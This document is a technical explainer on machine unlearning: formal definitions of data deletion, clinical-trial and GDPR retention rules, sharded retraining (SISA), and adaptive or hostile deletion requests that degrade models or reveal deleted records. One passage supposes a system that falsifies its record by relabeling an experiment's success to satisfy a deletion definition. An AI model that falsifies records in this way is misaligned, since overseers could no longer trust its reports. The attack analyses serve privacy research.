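- In the ideal execution, Alice is absent. A dummy sends the system the messages in $q$ in the same order, whatever the system answers. The system uses different random bits, $R'$, and ends in state $s'$. An algorithm called the *simulator* chooses $R'$ after seeing $q$, $R$ and $s$.

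The system meets the definition if a single simulator, for every possible Alice and every possible environment, makes $R'$ and $R$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable and makes $s'$ equal to $s$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The usual simulator picks $R'$ at random from all the bits that would have led from $q$ to $s$. Messages from other people and ordinary luck must be enough to account for the system's present state.

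For example, suppose a system starts with a random secret digit, adds every number that people send and keeps only the last digit of the total. It starts with 3, Alice sends 4 and Bob sends 2, so it holds 9. Without Alice, a starting digit of 7 would also have led to 9, and 7 was as likely as 3. The system can therefore ignore Alice's request and still meet the definition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. (Cohen and colleagues give a version of this example with bits.)

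Alice never writes the originals in the ideal execution, but Bob's copies still appear there because the dummy posts whatever Bob posted. The definition doesn't require Bob's behaviour to make sense without her.

### Who chose B?

Whether the laboratory's system meets the definition depends on whether the system or someone outside it chose B. Suppose the system only stores results. It showed Alice's report to an outside scientist, who decided to run B and sent back the message "B succeeded". In the ideal execution, the dummy sends the same message. Once the system has removed Alice's report, it holds the same single result in both executions, so it meets the definition exactly. A reader who knows how the scientist decides still reaches 0.875, but that doesn't stop the system from meeting the definition, just as Bob's copies don't stop the board from meeting it.

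Now suppose the system makes the choice. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and requests B if $u$ is below a threshold, which is 0.5 when there is no report. The instruments, which count as part of the environment, return only "success" or "failure", and the system records the result under the experiment it requested. To end with a success recorded under B when Alice is absent, the system needs a $u'$ below 0.5.

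Under the deterministic rule, a report of 1 always leads to B. The simulator would have to choose a $u'$ below 0.5 every time, whereas a truly random number is below 0.5 only half the time. It could instead choose a higher number in some fraction $m$ of runs and accept the wrong final state in those. The definition then requires $m \le \delta$ and $\tfrac12 \le e^{\varepsilon}m + \delta$, which together give

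$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{2(1+e^{\varepsilon})}.$$

The deterministic rule fails for practical purposes because, with $\delta$ set to one in a million, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 13, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of roughly 500,000.

The randomised rule sets the threshold at 0.75 after a report of 1. It requests B in 75% of runs, so the simulator chooses a $u'$ below 0.5 in 75% of runs and above it in 25%. A truly random number would fall on each side of 0.5 half the time. The probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5 below 0.5 and 2 above it, so the rule meets the definition with $\varepsilon = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\delta = 0$. If Alice's report guides three such choices, the factor can reach 8, and $\varepsilon$ is about 2.1.

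The system must also discard $u$ after using it. Suppose it drew 0.6, requested B and stored the number. Without a report, 0.6 would have led to C, so the stored record could exist only if there had been a report.

Cohen and colleagues also restate deletion-as-confidentiality in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and this version gives 0.69 for the randomised rule too. The two definitions differ when the outside scientist chooses, because deletion-as-confidentiality forbids showing her the report at all.

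These verdicts depend on what counts as part of the system. Suppose the instruments reply "B succeeded" and the system stores the replies but not its own requests. The dummy's messages then produce the same record whatever the system would have requested, so even the deterministic rule passes. There is a similar loophole if a scientist approves each suggestion the system makes and the system stores only what she approved. In the protein project at Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 chose the mixtures while the staff chose which reagents to buy. Under the definition, the staff's purchases could stand unless the company counted its staff as part of the system.

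The ideal execution also differs from the counterfactual record. The dummy replies "success" even if the system has requested C, although nobody knows whether C would have succeeded. A system could exploit this by tossing a coin when Alice asks for deletion and, on tails, relabeling B's success as a success of C. It would be falsifying its record, yet it would meet the definition exactly, even under the deterministic rule, because deletion-as-control limits how the system's contents may depend on Alice but does not require them to be true.

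### History independence

Cohen and colleagues connect their definition to an older idea in computer science. A data structure is *history independent* if its layout in memory reveals only its present contents, not the operations that produced them. Hash tables, a common way to store records, often lack this property. Unlike sorted lists, many of them mark a deleted record's slot instead of clearing it. The mark shows that a record was there, and its position gives information about which one.

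The retraining standard is a form of history independence applied to a trained model instead of a memory layout. The model should reveal no more than one trained from scratch on the current dataset would.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a history-independent system meets deletion-as-control, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if it supports *logical deletion*, meaning that deleting Alice after a series of operations leaves the same contents as running the series without her operations. (Their version of history independence allows people to choose each operation after seeing the answers to earlier ones.) A store of results that other people submit supports logical deletion, but a system that picks its own experiments generally doesn't, because without Alice's report it might have recorded the same "success" under C.

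*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* lists deletion-as-control among the definitions that retraining satisfies. Its reason is that a system that retrains needs to store only the dataset, which is the same in both executions. The dataset is the same if the outside scientist chose B, but it can differ if the system chose B.

Some researchers reject any definition of deletion that a system can meet by doing nothing. Deletion-as-control is such a definition, because it allows a company that has deleted its dataset to leave a differentially private model unchanged. Thudi and others argued in 2022 that unlearning is not well defined under a definition of this kind. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because there is almost nothing to remove if one person had almost no influence on the model.

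Their answer is weaker for groups, as they acknowledge, because the guarantee weakens with each deletion. If everyone in the dataset asks for deletion, the company may keep a model that works as well as before, whereas the retraining standard would require a model no better than one trained on no data.

### Rules that keep the data

Regulators of medical research often prefer to keep the data. In *Data Retention When Subjects Withdraw from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2008) states that when someone leaves a trial, sponsors must keep all the data collected from that person up to that point and include it in later analyses as appropriate. The document is non-binding guidance, but the FDA bases the policy on its regulations and still lists the guidance as final.

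The first reason is the safety of other people. If participants who suffered side effects could remove their data, the sponsor might not know to change the trial or warn the others. The second reason is to avoid bias. People who leave because a treatment failed or harmed them differ from those who stay, so removing their results would make the treatment look better than it is. An unscrupulous sponsor could even encourage selected participants to withdraw. The FDA also argues on ethical grounds that a trial with invalid results has exposed everyone in it to risk for nothing. In 1996 it had already rejected a proposal to let representatives of emergency patients block the use of their data, writing that having been in a study "cannot be taken back".

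Adaptive assignment strengthens the case for keeping data, although none of these reasons concerns it. If Alice's report stays in the record, an analyst can ignore the design rule and still get the correct answer, 0.875. In the ECMO trial, removing the second infant's outcome would have left no results for conventional care.

The FDA's policy gives people who withdraw their consent some control over data they provided while they still trusted the study, which partly answers the objection that they lose it. Investigators must keep the data confidential, and if a participant refuses further follow-up, they may not consult that person's medical records for the study, although they may look at public records such as death records. As further safeguards, *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, a Canadian position statement on emergency research, recommends keeping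 only a predefined minimum of data, without names, and telling participants about this in the first letter they receive.

Other rules and trials allow more choice. HHS (2010), the FDA's parent department, tells investigators in research it conducts or supports that they "may" keep and analyse data collected before a participant withdraws. *The Dialogue study*, a Danish trial of virtual-reality therapy for eating disorders, asks people who leave whether they want their data deleted. They can choose deletion until the researchers publish, anonymise or share the data.

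*Reducing attrition within clinical trials* reviewed the documents of 50 trials and found that 19 offered patients a choice about deletion. None of the patient leaflets explained how deletion might affect the results.

European law starts from the opposite default. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis for using the data exists. Article 17(3)(d) exempts scientific research only where erasure would probably make the aims of the research impossible to achieve or "seriously impair" them.

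The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, reads the exception narrowly. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, require researchers to show that keeping the data is strictly necessary and to consider each request individually. If a study has many participants, erasing one person's data may do little harm. Researchers have a better case for refusing if there are few participants and each matters to the outcome, or if the study follows a trend over time and is still running when the request arrives.

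The EDPB gives the example of an institute that studies the history of an open-source program. A developer who has changed his first name asks it to delete an entry that lists him under the old one. The institute may refuse, because its research has to show who worked on the program at each point.

When early results decide what happens to later participants, the number of participants is a poor guide to how much one person's data matters. A trial may have thousands of participants even though results from the first few determined most of its assignments. If one of those few asked for erasure, the researchers could argue that the loss would seriously impair the study, but they would have to show that this was true of that person's data.

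If they did erase Alice's report, B's result could probably stay. Garg and colleagues read the regulation as requiring deletion of the data but not of everything derived from them, and quote a provision that withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A regulator might still have to decide whether the note "the laboratory chose B" is personal data about Alice, since it reveals her report to anyone who knows the rule.

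### Choosing a definition for a purpose

If Alice wants nobody to learn her report, the retraining standard is too weak, because a reader who knows the rule can still infer what she reported with probability 0.875. Deletion-as-confidentiality is the right standard for her, but the laboratory has to plan for it before her test. A rule that never uses results satisfies the weaker variant exactly, as long as the laboratory publishes nothing else that depends on her report. Once a deterministic rule has led to a public request for B, the laboratory cannot withdraw that request.

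Alice may want less than that. If she only wants the laboratory to stop using her report, deletion-as-control fits. Or she may want to keep it from casual readers, which the laboratory could do by withholding the design rule. None of these definitions measures how hard it is to find something out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and compare it with Google's practice under European law of removing a link from searches for a person's name but leaving it in other searches.

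Correcting an error calls for both the retraining standard and a public note of what went wrong, because the right probability depends on why the laboratory deleted the report. Treating deletion as confidentiality would forbid the note, since the system would not be allowed to remember even that it had deleted something.

Regulators sometimes want to take away what an organisation gained from data it should never have used. The US Federal Trade Commission first required this of an algorithm's owner in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum. Cohen and colleagues think differential privacy should not protect a company from such an order, even though it can satisfy their definition. If the laboratory had tested Alice without her consent, such an order might also cover B's result, because without her data the laboratory would have had only an even chance of running B. Whoever took part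 in B may have consented, but would lose their contribution because of what the laboratory did to Alice.

The three definitions fit dangerous content worst because they all depend on where the system's contents came from. If twenty later experiments refined a deleted hazardous protocol, the retraining standard keeps all twenty. Deletion-as-control keeps any that outside scientists chose and sent in. Deletion-as-confidentiality would remove refinements that depended on the deleted datum, but it would let the system keep a copy of the same protocol that somebody else had sent in independently. To remove a hazard, the laboratory has to consider what a person could do with the contents, and it may have to delete data that never depended on the original protocol.

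## Deletion requests that respond to published results

People often decide what to delete by looking at what a system has published. If security researchers show that a company's model exposes one group of customers, members of that group will probably ask the company to delete their data. Their requests then depend on the model, and therefore on random choices the company made in training. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) found that such requests can break a deletion method that exactly matches retraining when requests don't depend on the model.

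### The request protocol

Gupta and colleagues describe an exchange between a company and a *requester*, who stands for everyone who might ask for a change. The company trains on a dataset $D^0$ with an algorithm $A$. The result, $\theta^0$, may be one model or several. The company publishes something based on it, $\psi^0$, which could be the models themselves or only their predictions, and it keeps whatever it needs for later deletions. Each round $t$ then goes as follows:

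1. The requester looks at everything the company has published so far and picks a request $u^t$, either to delete a point or to add one.
2. The company's deletion algorithm works out updated models $\theta^t$ from the request, the dataset and whatever the company kept.
3. The company publishes $\psi^t$ and updates the dataset to $D^t$.

Requests are *fixed* if the requester ignores everything the company publishes and could have written the whole list in advance.

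The deletion algorithm meets the definition with parameters $(\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$ if the following holds for every starting dataset, every requester and every round. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the requests, every set $E$ of possible models satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\theta^t \in E \,\big|\, u^1,\dots,u^t\big] \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr\big[A(D^t) \in E\big] + \beta.$$

The inequality means that no outcome is much more probable after deletions without full retraining than after retraining from scratch on the data the company has now. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the small share of request sequences for which this may fail. Unlike $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishability, the inequality runs in only one direction, because Gupta and colleagues want to rule out strong evidence that the company did not retrain but don't mind if an observer becomes convinced that it did.

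### Training on shards

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to speed up retraining that works with almost any kind of model. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the data at random into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a point, the company removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. The company can save more time by adding each shard's data to training in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the copy saved just before the slice that contained the point.

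With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among a model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

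SISA meets the definition with $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 0$ if deletion requests are fixed in advance. Suppose the company has three shards and Alice asks for deletion for reasons unrelated to the split. Her request gives no information about where Bob's point is, so his point is still in each shard with probability 1/3, as it would be after a fresh split. The same is true of everyone else who stays. The shards and the models trained on them therefore have the same distribution as if the company had split the remaining data afresh and trained new models.

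The argument fails if Alice's request does depend on the split. SISA keeps the original split for as long as it runs, whereas full retraining would draw a new one. The split is an example of *hidden randomness*, random bits that a system draws during training and reuses for later deletions.

### When every point appears twice

Gupta and colleagues prove that the failure can be complete, using a dataset that contains every point twice. The company splits it into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table, which returns a point's label if the point is in the shard and "don't know" otherwise. The company publishes only the result of the majority vote.

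If the two copies of a point are in different shards, two models output its label and outvote the third. If both copies are in the same shard, two models output "don't know" and the vote is wrong. The second copy lands in a different shard from the first with probability 2/3, so the vote is right on about two-thirds of the points.

The requester now deletes exactly the points that the vote got right. In every pair that remains, both copies are in the same shard, so the vote is wrong on all the remaining data. Full retraining would split the pairs again and bring accuracy back to about two-thirds.

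With 300 pairs, for example, about 200 are deleted and 100 remain. A fresh split would put both copies in the same shard for all 100 remaining pairs with probability $3^{-100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-48}$. After the deletions, this outcome is certain. The definition would need an $\alpha$ of about 110 to allow it, and a larger $\alpha$ for larger datasets. So no fixed $\alpha$ is large enough for every dataset, as long as $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are below 1/4.

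The surviving lookup tables contain none of the deleted labels, so the people who left have not obviously lost any privacy. But the company promised a model like a retrained one, and anyone who sees this model fail on every point knows that the company did not keep that promise.

Real datasets rarely contain exact duplicates, so Gupta and colleagues also tried 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Each shard's model returned the label of the nearest training image if that image was close enough. Together, the three models labeled about 91% of new images correctly. After the requester deleted 200 or more correctly classified images, accuracy on the rest fell below a cutoff more often than it did after full retraining. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the largest difference, which makes the result look somewhat more significant than it is.

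### Keeping the split secret

A requester can exploit the split only by learning about it from what the company publishes. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask the company to add noise to its published outputs so that they reveal little about the hidden randomness. Let $r$ be that randomness, and suppose the company draws its $m$ pieces independently. The outputs, taken together, must be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private *in $r$*, meaning that changing one piece of $r$ must leave them $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable from before. This protects the random bits but not anyone's data. In the duplicates example, publishing all three lookup tables merged into one would reveal the entire dataset but nothing about the split.

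Suppose a deletion algorithm meets the definition with $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma)$ for fixed requests, and the published outputs are differentially private in $r$ with $\varepsilon \le 1/2$ and $\delta < \varepsilon$. Gupta and colleagues prove that the algorithm then also meets the definition for adaptive requests, with the weaker parameters

$$\alpha' = \alpha + \varepsilon', \qquad \beta' = \beta e^{\varepsilon'} + \sqrt{\delta'}, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma + \sqrt{\delta'},$$

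where

$$\varepsilon' = O\big(\varepsilon^2 m + m\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \delta' = e^{-\varepsilon^2 m} + O\big(m\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\big).$$

The symbol $O$ leaves out constant factors.

The proof relies on *max-information*, which measures how far learning one thing can raise the probability of another. The max-information between $X$ and $Z$ is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\Pr[X = x \mid Z = z] \le 2^k \Pr[X = x]$$

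for all $x$ and $z$. It is a worst case, whereas mutual information is an average. In the duplicates example, the requests reveal which pairs the split separated. Learning that a pair stayed together raises the probability of that from 1/3 to 1, and learning that it was separated raises the probability from 2/3 to 1. With 200 separated pairs and 100 unseparated ones, the requests make the true pattern about $2^{275}$ times as probable as it was beforehand.

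Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) showed in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* that differential privacy keeps max-information small. When an analyst chooses a statistical test after looking at the data, and that choice has a max-information of $k$ bits, dividing the significance threshold by $2^k$ controls the rate of false discoveries. At three bits, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00625.

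Gupta and colleagues use this result in four steps:

1. The requester works out the requests from the published outputs. Processing a differentially private output further cannot make it less private, so the requests are also differentially private in $r$, and the max-information between the requests and $r$ is small.
2. Once the requests are in, imagine throwing $r$ away and drawing a new one from its distribution given those requests. The requests and $r$ have the same joint distribution as before, so this changes nothing.
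3. Because the max-information is small, the new $r$ is almost like one that the company drew without regard to the requests. Any event has at most $e^{\varepsilon'}$ times its original probability, plus $\sqrt{\delta'}$. This holds except for some unlucky request sequences, which have a total probability of at most $\sqrt{\delta'}$.
4. If $r$ has nothing to do with the requests, they might as well be fixed, and the guarantee for fixed requests applies.

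The bound from Rogers and colleagues covers only inputs that somebody draws independently, and they show that it can fail otherwise. In one construction, an algorithm first releases a short summary of the data. A second algorithm, which is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, then releases an output that reveals the whole dataset. Independence is easy to arrange for random bits. The record of an adaptive experiment doesn't have it, since each choice depends on earlier results, so a laboratory can't get the same bound by making its outputs differentially private in the record. (With $\delta = 0$ there is a bound for any distribution, but it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon m$.)

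In ordinary SISA the shards are not independent either, because a point in one shard can't be in another. Gupta and colleagues change this by drawing each of the $k$ shards separately, including each point with probability $1/k$. The hidden randomness then has just $k$ independent pieces, one for each shard. Some points land in several shards and others in none, and with six shards about a third of the data goes unused.

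### What the guarantee costs

The company can meet the privacy condition by adding noise to the vote. Suppose each prediction is $\varepsilon_0$-differentially private in the models. The privacy loss builds up with every prediction, and the company has to retrain everything from scratch once it has served more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon_0^2\,\ln(1/\delta)} \right\rfloor$$

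of them.

Gupta and colleagues admit that their theorems won't give useful parameters in most realistic settings because of the constants in the max-information bound. They hope that later work will improve the constants, but larger problems remain even if every constant is 1. With 10,000 shards, two possible labels and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.001$, a standard noisy vote returns the models' answer 99.3% of the time when they all agree. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 10^{-15}$, the company can serve three predictions before it has to retrain all 10,000 models. Even then, $\alpha$ is about 9, so an outcome can be about 8,000 times as probable as it would be after retraining. With the six shards from the experiments below, $\sqrt{\delta'}$ is at least 0.47, and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are at least that large.

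Adaptive requests can also make deletion slower. With independent shards, each point is in one shard on average, but a requester who can tell which points are in several might ask to delete those. For a million points, with 99% probability, a fixed request requires retraining at most four models and an adaptive one at most seven.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues also attacked ordinary SISA when the company publishes the models themselves. They trained neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each with two and with six shards. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about their own training data, so the requester guesses that a point belongs to the shard whose model is most confident in the correct label. These guesses were better than chance but unreliable. On CIFAR-10, 30% were right with six shards and 66% with two.

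The requester then deletes every point that seems to be in the first half of the shards, which removes about half the data. The researchers check whether the models from the targeted shards are now less accurate on average than the others. Under full retraining this would happen in half of all runs, because nothing distinguishes one shard from another. They run each set-up 300 times, then repeat the runs with different amounts of noise in training. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of runs in which the targeted models do worse, along with the accuracy of the vote after the deletions.

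| Data and shards | Targeted models worse, no noise | Targeted models worse, most noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, most noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 89.0–95.2% | 49.0–60.3% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 94.7–98.7% | 49.3–60.7% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 | 81.9–89.9% | 47.7–59.0% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | 97.6–99.9% | 49.7–61.0% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
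| MNIST, 6 | 84.9–92.2% | 49.3–60.7% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, 2 | 92.7–97.6% | 49.7–61.0% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

Without noise, SISA clearly fails to match retraining. With the most noise, all six intervals include 50%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that modest noise is enough to stop the attack, even though their theorem requires far more.

That conclusion is a little too strong. All six intervals are centred above 50%, at about 55% on average. Over 1,800 runs, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in ten thousand times. The noise removed most, but not all, of the attack's success, and a requester who guessed the shards better might recover some of it.

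### Methods that don't need a secret

Deterministic methods have no random bits for a requester to exploit. Exact likelihood removal is deterministic, since the coin's posterior after a deletion depends only on the remaining tosses. Methods that draw their random bits after a request arrives are also safe, because nobody can base a request on bits that don't exist yet. Several methods for convex problems, where the best model is comparatively easy to find, work this way. They move close to the new best model, then add fresh noise to hide the remaining distance. Another approach trains a complex model on data that nobody can ask to delete, then fits it to users' data with a convex final step.

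The classification isn't always clear. Cohen and colleagues call the k-means method of Ginart and colleagues deterministic, while Gupta and colleagues list it among the methods that depend on randomness from training. Gupta and colleagues' description fits better, because the method picks its starting centres at random and keeps them through later deletions.

Cohen and colleagues also find three gaps in the definition that Gupta and colleagues use. It covers the current models but not everything else the company keeps, so traces of a deleted point could show up in a later model. It fixes the number of rounds in advance, so a requester can't stop at a convenient moment. And it runs in one direction only. Their adaptive version of history independence closes all three gaps. If it holds with $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ in a comparison that uses new random bits, the system also meets the older definition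 for any $\beta > 0$, with

$$\alpha = 3\varepsilon, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2\delta}{\beta} + \frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this gives an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and a $\gamma$ of about 0.002.

Their work also offers a defence of SISA. History independence compares the real system with one built from scratch on the current data, which may use either the old random bits or new ones. Cohen and colleagues describe a hash table that passes this test only with the old bits. SISA behaves the same way if it stores a training seed for each model and a random number for each record that determines its shard. Rebuilding SISA with the old bits puts every remaining point back in its old shard and produces the same models. The duplicates example shows that SISA fails the test with new bits.

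Passing with the old bits satisfies deletion-as-control, which allows Alice's past effects on other people to remain. If Alice had never joined but everyone else had sent the same requests, the company would have had the same models. The duplicates example is a failure if the company promised a model like a newly trained one, but not if it promised only to stop using Alice's data.

Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, also strengthen the definition by making it two-sided and allowing no exceptions for unlucky request sequences. They prove a different reduction from adaptive to fixed requests, which requires the outputs to be differentially private with respect to the remaining records rather than the random bits. Their method trains by gradient descent with added noise, which both protects the people whose records remain and removes the influence of deleted records. They reject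 matching retraining as the goal, because even exact retraining can reveal a deleted record when requests are adaptive.

### Requesters who want to do damage

In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) ask how much hostile requesters could reduce a model's accuracy even if the company correctly handles each request by retraining from scratch. The loss depends on whether the requesters see the updated model between requests (which makes them *adaptive*) and whether they know the rest of the dataset (which makes them *collective*). Novelists who decide through their guild to withdraw their novels act collectively, while patients in a medical study usually don't know who else took part. Cianfarani and Cohen allow non-adaptive requesters to see the first model, so the requester in the duplicates example would count as non-adaptive under their definition.

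In their theoretical model, the population consists of several groups, each with its own yes-or-no label. The best the company can do is memorise the label of every group in its data and guess the rest. Deleting a group's points makes no difference until the last one is gone. The company then has to guess that group's label, and the overall error rises by half of the group's share of the population.

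A requester with a limited number of deletions therefore faces the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the items with the most total value without going over a weight limit. A group's value is its share of the population, and its weight is the number of points it has in the data. Suppose three groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and have 5, 3 and 2 points. Five deletions could remove the largest group and raise the error to 20%, or remove the other two and raise it to 30%.

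Collective requesters know the group sizes, which are the weights in the knapsack problem, while individual requesters know only how large each group tends to be. Suppose two groups are equally common and the requesters can make just enough deletions to remove a group of average size. In a large dataset, each group is above its average size about half the time. Collective requesters fail only if both groups are too large, so they succeed about 3/4 of the time. Individual requesters have to pick a group without knowing its size, so they succeed about 1/2 of the time. Coordination therefore increases the expected damage by a factor of 1.5 in this example. Other examples might give a larger factor, since nobody has proved an upper limit.

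Seeing updated models doesn't help collective requesters if they plan perfectly. The final model depends only on which points remain, and someone who knows the whole dataset can work out the best set of deletions in advance. Individual requesters do gain something, because after deleting one group they know how large it was and can choose the next one to suit the deletions they have left. The largest gain Cianfarani and Cohen found was about 6%, in an example with two groups of roughly 41% each and a third of 18%.

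They also trained a neural network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, and retrained from scratch after each batch. Finding the best deletions is impractical at this scale, so one of their requesters ranks images by *Shapley value*, the average change in accuracy from adding a data point to different subsets of the data. The researchers estimated these values with a simpler model.

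| Order of deletion | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---:|
| Random | 83.2% |
| By Shapley value, ranked once | 81.6% |
| By Shapley value, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

Deleting images according to a ranking made once does little more damage than deleting them at random, but updating the ranking lowers the company's score by another 19 points. Cianfarani and Cohen attribute this to adaptivity. According to their theorem, however, requesters who know the whole dataset don't need to see the company's updated models. They could train their own models on the remaining images and update the ranking themselves. The drop to 62.7% is therefore better evidence of how much revising a poor plan improves it than of any danger in publishing updated models.

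The experiment provides less evidence about individual requesters. When the researchers ranked each image using a separate sample of images, the deletions did less damage than random ones, probably because the estimates were too noisy. Another requester deleted the images that the model classified most confidently, and a third deleted those most vulnerable to membership inference. Neither of these two did noticeably more damage when it could respond to updated models.

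The damage also depends on the deletion method. Relabelling, which keeps training the old model with random labels on the deleted images, gave a broadly similar pattern to retraining. SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the deleted images, lost little or no accuracy. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that SCRUB may resist adaptive requesters better. But if retraining gives 62.7% accuracy and SCRUB stays far above that, then SCRUB doesn't produce the model that retraining would, and a company that uses SCRUB keeps a good model by falling short of the retraining standard.

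All these results come from one kind of network and one dataset. They also leave out anything the company could do to counter the deletions, such as collecting new images to replace the deleted ones.

### A dataset that the deleted datum shaped

The protocol of Gupta and colleagues can accommodate a laboratory that chooses its own experiments, because requests can add data as well as delete them. In the example with Alice, the laboratory publishes its posterior after her report, the design rule uses it to choose B, and the requester adds B's success to the dataset. In the next round, Alice asks for deletion.

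The dataset $D^t$ now contains only B's success, and likelihood removal gives exactly the same result as retraining on it. The calculation is deterministic, so it meets the definition with $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 0$ against every possible requester. But a reader who knows the design rule can still infer what Alice reported from the choice of B.

The definition compares the laboratory's answer with $A(D^t)$, where $D^t$ already contains the experiment chosen because of Alice's report. It allows additions to depend on earlier outputs in any way, but it does not account for which additions would have been made without her report.

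Under the randomised rule, keeping the random draw secret doesn't help either, because the record would still show that the laboratory ran B.

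## When exact retraining still reveals the deleted record

Chourasia and Shah showed that surviving data can reveal a deleted record even without any experiments. If people's deletion requests depend on what a system has published, the deleted record can influence which data remain for retraining.

### A sum that gives away a deleted number

Suppose a system holds a few numbers and publishes their sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise everyone else does. The system then publishes the sum of what is left. Chourasia and Shah compare two datasets that differ in one record:

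| Original data | First sum | Deleted | Final sum |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2, −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 |

The final sums are exactly what retraining would give, but someone who knows how people react can tell from the final sum whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, without having seen the first sum or any of the requests. In a more realistic case with the same structure, a published model shows that one person was in the training data, and other members of that person's group may then ask for deletion. If they do, the next model covers the group poorly, which reveals that the person belonged to it.

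The observer in these examples sees only what the system publishes after the deletion. Chourasia and Shah exclude attacks that compare releases from before and after the deletion, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request.

Their first theorem gives a version with many requests. A database starts with an odd number of distinct values, and the system publishes the exact median after every change. Each request replaces one record with another. The requester reads the first median and replaces randomly chosen records with copies of that value. At step $i$, the owner of the original median record replaces it with a different value.

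Take the values 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, with a median of 40. If the requester turns 30 and 50 into 40s, and the owner of the original 40 then replaces it with 90, the database holds 20, 40, 40, 60 and 90. The median is still 40, the value its owner has just deleted. This works whenever the requester has overwritten at least one record below the median and one above it. For $i > 3$, that has probability at least

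$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^{i-3},$$

or about 99.2% for a deletion at step 10. The system computes every median from scratch, so it matches retraining perfectly, even against adaptive requesters. Definitions that assume fixed requests offer no more protection here, though according to Cianfarani and Cohen they remain popular.

### Leaks through stored state

A system can also reveal deleted records through the data it stores between releases, even when people fix their requests in advance. The usual definitions compare each release separately with retraining and let the system keep private internal data. Chourasia and Shah state in their second theorem that such a system can meet the definition at every release and still reveal every deleted record to an observer who waits long enough.

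Their example counts how many people in a database have some property. The system also keeps a secret count, $d_i$, of how many of the $i$ records replaced so far had the property. After step $i$ it publishes

$$\text{current count} + \frac{d_i}{i} + \text{Laplace noise of scale } \frac1\varepsilon,$$

where Laplace noise is a standard choice in differential privacy. Since $d_i/i$ is between 0 and 1, each release is $(\varepsilon, 0)$-indistinguishable from a fresh noisy count. But a deleted person's property stays in the secret count forever and shifts the $j$-th release by $1/j$. At most, release $j$ can change the logarithm of an observer's odds by $\varepsilon/j$. These maximum changes add up to infinity, and Chourasia and Shah conclude that the observer eventually learns the answer.

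The infinite total assumes the most revealing possible output at every release. The average evidence from release $j$ is about $\varepsilon^2/(2j^2)$, which adds up to a finite amount, so the earlier conclusion doesn't follow. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a deletion at step 10, an observer who starts from even odds would guess correctly at most about 58% of the time, even after infinitely many releases.

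The theorem holds if we change the example slightly. Suppose the system stores each deleted person's property as a separate bit and adds one whole bit to each release, using every bit repeatedly. Each release still meets the definition, but the noise now averages out. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the average noise over 100 releases of the same bit has a standard deviation of 0.14, so an observer who knows the current count can easily tell a 0 from a 1.

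Chourasia and Shah respond by banning hidden state. The system must publish its whole model, and the next deletion may use only that model, the database and the request. This rule is broad because it bans even stored figures that leak nothing. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that a system can't do without stored information altogether. If two datasets produce the same model, but deleting the same records from each should produce very different models, a method that sees only the original model and the deleted records can't determine which new model to produce. Chourasia and Shah's rule avoids this problem because it lets the system keep the remaining data.

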